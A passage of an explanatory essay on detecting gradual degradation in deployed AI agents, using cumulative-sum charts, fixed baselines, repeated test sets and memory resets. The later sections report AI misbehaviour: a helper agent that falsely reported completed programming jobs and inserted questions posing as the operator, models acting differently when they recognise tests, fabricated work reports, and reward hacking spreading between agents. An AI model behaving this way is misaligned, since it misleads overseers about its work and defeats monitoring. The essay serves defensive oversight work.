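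The chart keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each failure adds ln(p₁/p₀) and each success adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), where p₀ is now the normal failure rate and p₁ is the rate the owner wants to detect. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives this formula for surgical results. With rates of 2% and 4%, a failure adds 0.693 and a success subtracts 0.021, so about 34 successes cancel one failure. The chart raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, here 4, so six failures almost in a row are enough to trigger it.

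If the total would fall below zero, the chart sets it to zero. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, explains that this lets the chart detect a decline quickly even after a run of good results. Without the floor, 1,000 requests at the normal rate would leave the total at about −6 on average, and if the agent then got worse, the total would have to climb back to zero before it could rise far enough to trigger an alarm.

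At a 4% failure rate, the total rises by an average of 0.0079 per request (0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206), so it would take about 500 requests to reach the alarm threshold of 4. The floor shortens the average to roughly 410 because it keeps the total from dropping below zero. The shop would usually get an alarm within a week or so of the rise in the failure rate, though in some cases it would take much longer.

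The threshold also determines how often the chart raises an alarm when nothing has changed.

| Threshold | Average requests until an alarm at 4% | Average requests between false alarms at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 280 | 3,300 |
| 4 | 410 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 540 | 28,000 |

With a threshold of 4, the shop gets a false alarm about every 20 weeks. That is acceptable if an alarm only leads someone to spend an hour reading recent failures, but less so if it triggers an automatic shutdown.

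*Severe head injury in children*, a study of deaths in intensive care, used limits of 4.6 and 2.9 for error rates of 1% and 5%, and reset its chart to zero after an alarm. Those error rates apply to a single test that ends with a decision, but a chart that runs indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm at any threshold.

A threshold that works in one deployment may not work in another. *KAISEN* (2026) tested such charts on software that predicts patients' risks, using three cohorts generated from different random seeds. At one setting, all 27 false alarms came from one cohort and seven of the eight missed declines came from another. The paper recommends choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance and calibrating the chart on data from the site where it will run. It also warns that a threshold high enough to avoid all false alarms can leave a worsening system in use longer.

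The chart depends on an accurate estimate of the normal failure rate. An estimate of 2% from 1,140 requests has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. If the true normal rate were 2.8%, false alarms would come roughly every 1,500 requests instead of every 10,000. The chart also detects small rises poorly, because its total tends to climb only when the failure rate exceeds about 2.9%.

Requests may also get harder, as the waste did when people returned to Google's offices. Surgeons face the same problem with sicker patients. *Debate* describes a version of the chart that first estimates each patient's risk of death, p. To test whether the odds of death have doubled, the chart adds ln(2/(1 + p)) for a death and subtracts ln(1 + p) for a survival. In the shop, a failure on an easy request with a 1% risk would add 0.68, while a failure on a hard one with a 30% risk would add only 0.43.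 This requires a model that predicts difficulty, and retraining it on the agent's recent failures could hide a decline, as with Amazon's worn suction cups.

Failures can also come in clusters. If the payment system goes down for ten minutes and eight refunds fail, the chart raises an alarm even though the agent is working as before. Counting failures with the same cause as one event prevents these false alarms, provided someone records the cause.

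### When the baseline moves

Many monitoring systems compare this week with last week, or with the average of the past month. If failures grow by 5% a week, they double in about 14 weeks (1.05¹⁴ = 1.98), but no week looks much worse than the one before.

| Week | Failure rate | Expected failures in 500 requests | Increase over the previous week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 10.0 | – |
| 5 | 2.6% | 12.8 | 0.6 |
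| 10 | 3.3% | 16.3 | 0.8 |
| 14 | 4.0% | 19.8 | 0.9 |

The increase is always less than one failure a week, while chance typically moves the weekly count by three or four. Comparing the current week with the average of the previous four isn't much better, because throughout the decline the current week is only about 13% worse than that average.

A cumulative-sum chart has the same weakness if its normal rate is updated every week. The actual failure rate would always be 1.05 times the normal rate, but the chart's total tends to rise only when the actual rate is more than about 1.4 times the normal rate. With the normal rate fixed at 2%, the chart would probably raise an alarm before failures had doubled.

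The baseline should therefore stay fixed until someone deliberately changes it, for instance because the shop has given the agent a new kind of work. Recording the date, the reason, and the old and new rates for each change makes it possible to spot small adjustments that add up to a large one.

### Repeating the same tasks

A fixed test set can serve as a reference for an agent, as the ceiling markers did for the CoBots. The shop's owner might choose 200 past requests with known correct outcomes and run them every month with the agent's current model, instructions, tools and memory. The test should include the memory because an agent whose notes have lost a condition on refunds might pass with an empty memory and still give wrong refunds to real customers.

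The test should run on a copy of the live agent that can't reach customers or move money, and the owner should delete the copy afterwards. If the test ran on the live agent itself, the practice refunds could end up in its notes, and the agent might find the test answers there next month.

When the tasks stay the same, as in Google's recreated waste scenes, harder work can't explain a lower score. Comparing the results task by task also makes a small test more sensitive. Suppose the agent passes 160 of 200 tasks in January and 151 in February. If the owner compares only the totals, the difference of nine could easily be due to chance. But if the owner compares each task, they might find that 12 changed from pass to fail and three from fail to pass. If the agent's ability hadn't changed, flips in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5%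 of the time.

Ordinary requests make a poor test set because 200 of them produce only about four failures at a 2% failure rate. A more informative set includes difficult cases and at least one task for every important rule. A few tasks should start from a record long enough to trigger compaction. Summer Yue's toy inbox was too small to trigger it.

The test adds 200 tasks a month, and someone has to update the correct answers when the shop's policies change. It misses types of request that nobody thought to include and problems that arise only from a particular sequence of events.

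### Counting retries and corrections

The STRANDS recovery counts showed far more trouble than the number of failed runs did. An agent's program can likewise record every repeated request, timeout and restart, which adds very little overhead and can reveal a problem before many tasks fail.

For example, suppose the agent can try to reach the payment system up to three times per request, and each attempt fails independently 20% of the time. Only 0.8% of requests fail completely. If the failure rate per attempt rises to 30%, complete failures rise to 2.7%. According to the formula for comparing two periods, detecting the rise takes about 740 requests per period if the operator counts complete failures, but only about 290 if the operator counts failed first attempts.

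Interventions are harder to count because staff often fix small errors without recording them, as the caregiver in Barcelona did. A button marked "I had to correct this" lets staff record a correction in seconds, although busy staff will sometimes forget to press it. The owner should divide the count by the number of requests, because the count can also fall when staff use the agent less.

Neither count detects a confident error. If the agent refunds the wrong customer on the first attempt and nobody notices, there is no retry or correction to count.

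### Returning to a trusted memory

The STRANDS robots could correct their position estimates at the dock because its location was known. To give an agent a similar reference, a person can read through its memory, correct it and save a dated copy that the agent can't change. Each week, a program compares the current memory with that copy, restores any altered rule word for word and lists the new entries. A reviewer decides which entries to keep, and the approved version becomes the new reference copy.

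A regular reset can remove memory errors that haven't yet caused a visible failure, such as the shop agent Claudius's note about a meeting that never took place. If errors enter the memory at random times, a weekly reset leaves each one in place for three and a half days on average, or about 250 requests in the example. A daily reset would reduce that to about 36 requests but would need a reviewer every day.

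Checking 40 new entries a week takes 40 minutes at a minute each. Deleting all new entries without a review would be quicker, but it would remove customers' new addresses as well as the agent's mistakes.

A reset can also preserve an error. If the trusted copy contains a wrong rule, the program will restore that rule every week, just as a robot would adopt the wrong position if someone moved its dock. Facts in the copy can also go out of date, so each needs a date and a source. None of the agent deployments described earlier tested regular resets, so the best interval is unknown.

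### Daily summaries and talks with users

The CoBots' nightly synopsis worked partly because a server calculated it from the robots' logs. An agent's daily summary should likewise come from a separate program that counts the requests, failures, retries, corrections, refunds and changes to memory. It should also list the versions of the model and instructions in use, and show the fixed baseline beside each figure so that readers can notice a slow rise.

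The summary takes a few minutes to read and can reveal sudden changes, such as a day with twice the usual refunds, but it can only include logged information. Hafez and colleagues point out that detecting a message lost or altered between two steps requires a record of both what one step sent and what the next received. For an agent, that means saving both the text the model read and the files the program used to assemble it.

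Users know about some problems that logs don't record. In Erfurt, researchers phoned people every evening with a set list of questions. Every two weeks, the shop's owner could ask staff and some customers what they had to fix, what they no longer ask the agent to do, and how much time they spent on it.

If a problem affects 10% of users, calling five at random gives a 41% chance of reaching at least one affected user, and calling 20 gives 88%. Twenty calls of ten minutes take more than three hours, which may be too much to do every week. The calls also miss errors that users can't see, such as a refund that went to someone else.

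### Finding the cause by rerunning tasks

After an alarm, the owner can run the test outlined for the Project Vend shops, restoring the old memory, model or instructions one at a time. This is much easier with an agent than with a robot, because the owner can reload a dated copy of an agent's memory but can't return a worn gripper to its earlier condition.

Suppose the owner runs 200 difficult requests with five versions of the agent.

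| Version | Failures in 200 tasks |
|---|---|
| Everything current | 24 |
| Old memory, rest current | 8 |
| Old model, rest current | 22 |
| Old instructions, rest current | 25 |
| Everything old | 7 |

These hypothetical results suggest that the memory is causing the failures. The drop from 24 failures to eight is unlikely to be chance, while the difference between 24 and 22 easily could be. The version with everything old is a useful control because if it also failed 24 times, the cause would probably be outside the agent, such as a changed payment system.

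The owner can then narrow the search by removing half of the entries added since the old copy and repeating the test. If the failures disappear, the cause is in the removed half. If a single entry out of 64 is responsible, six rounds are enough to find it (2⁶ = 64). The method can fail if two entries cause failures only in combination.

The reliability of a rerun depends on how accurately it simulates the outside world. Biswas and Veloso could run several localisation methods on the same laser recordings because a different position estimate did not change the recording. An agent's choices, however, affect what happens next, so if the restored version looks up an order that the live agent never opened, there is no recorded reply to give it. The owner therefore needs a simulated shop with made-up orders and payments, and its differences from the real one may hide the problem. The supplier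 may also have withdrawn the old model, which would make that part of the test impossible.

Hafez and colleagues made a similar substitution in recorded conversations, replacing one message with another from the same conversation and leaving the surrounding text unchanged. Their measure of how much a message helps predict the reply fell by 87% to 92%, which suggests that the measure responds to the link between a message and its reply. However, they haven't tested it as an alarm and give no false-alarm rate or detection delay.

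### Springdrift's append-only record

Reruns depend on knowing exactly what was in the agent's memory on a given day. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a program for persistent agents that keeps ten append-only stores, covering facts, tasks, emails, past cases and other records. In normal operation the program adds lines and never changes or deletes old ones. It works out the current memory by replaying the lines in order, so stopping the replay at an earlier date should recover the memory as it was then. Git, a version-control system, saves regular backups and can send them to another computer.

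A separate log links each model call, tool request and safety decision to the event that started it. In one 56-second episode, the agent made six model calls and five tool calls, and Brady could reconstruct all of them from the log.

The evidence comes from one agent, Curragh, which worked for one operator over 23 days in 2026 and was active on 19 of them. Its files took up 41.3 megabytes. At that rate they would grow by less than a gigabyte a year, so storage is a minor concern.

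The record still had gaps. On 15 March, Curragh found that the detailed records of the previous day's work were missing, although the summaries had survived. On 28 March, it found tasks recorded as unfinished, with no text processed, even though its tools had returned results. An append-only store protects the lines written to it but can't recover lines the program never wrote.

Some entries were also misleading. The main agent passes some jobs to helper agents, and one of these could insert questions into the main agent's input as if the operator had typed them. A permanent log would keep attributing those questions to the operator. In another case, a helper reported success on four of five programming jobs without running any code.

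These errors make Springdrift's overall results hard to interpret. Of 494 entries in the agent's work diary, 77.5% record a success, but a language model wrote the entries and Brady did not systematically check their accuracy.

The program also monitored itself with scores such as "calm" and "desperation", which it calculated from tool errors and similar events. A faulty safety check once rejected every reply, even single words, for several hours. According to one appendix, the scores stayed calm because the calculation left out rejected replies. According to another, "desperation" rose from 0% to 80% in two steps. Brady later added rejected replies to the calculation, which may explain the difference. A simple outside count of delivered replies would have dropped to zero in either case.

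Springdrift also restarted crashed components and handled 714 model timeouts (about 38 per active day) without manual help. Brady gives only the total, so readers can't tell whether the timeouts became more frequent.

Brady searched the diary for words related to diagnosis, found 98 entries, and chose five episodes to illustrate what the system could do. In several of them, the agent used its records to find real faults, including the missing data. This is good evidence that such a record is feasible and can help with repairs. But Brady did not compare the agent with one that lacked the record, and does not claim that the results prove general effectiveness.

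### Where the comparison with robots fails

A CoBot drove under a ceiling marker the same way whether or not anyone was measuring its position, but a language model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the LessWrong contributor cheema, separates recognising a test from changing behaviour in response, since only the change in behaviour distorts the result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

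Other ways of overseeing agents are also becoming less dependable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor models are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

An agent is probably less likely to recognise test tasks taken from real work than invented ones, but it may still recognise them. The owner should also compare the test results with the payment records. If the agent follows the refund rule in every test but breaks it with real customers, the test is no longer a useful reference. A failed test is still informative, but a pass is weaker evidence than it would be for a robot.

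Agents also write reports about their own work. A false report can include a convincing explanation, unlike the false readings that a broken laser produced on a CoBot. For example, an agent can report a refund that it never made and give a plausible reason for issuing it. Its account can still help an investigator decide where to look.

Robots that share a building mostly fail separately, except when their shared software is faulty. Agents that read each other's work can pick up bad habits as well as useful methods. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents that rarely cheated alone often did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and that they carried the habit over to new tasks. Marking the cheat as rejected gave little protection. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes another experiment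 in which a cheat spread through a group, though some agents reported it. Such reports are worth collecting, but an operator can't rely on them.

The sample sizes and false-alarm rates above assume that failures are independent. Cheating that spreads between agents breaks that assumption, so 500 requests handled by ten agents that share notes may provide much less evidence than 500 separate ones. If an operator finds a cheat in the shared notes, deleting it would be safer than labeling it with a warning. The operator should also check the later work of any agent that has already read it.
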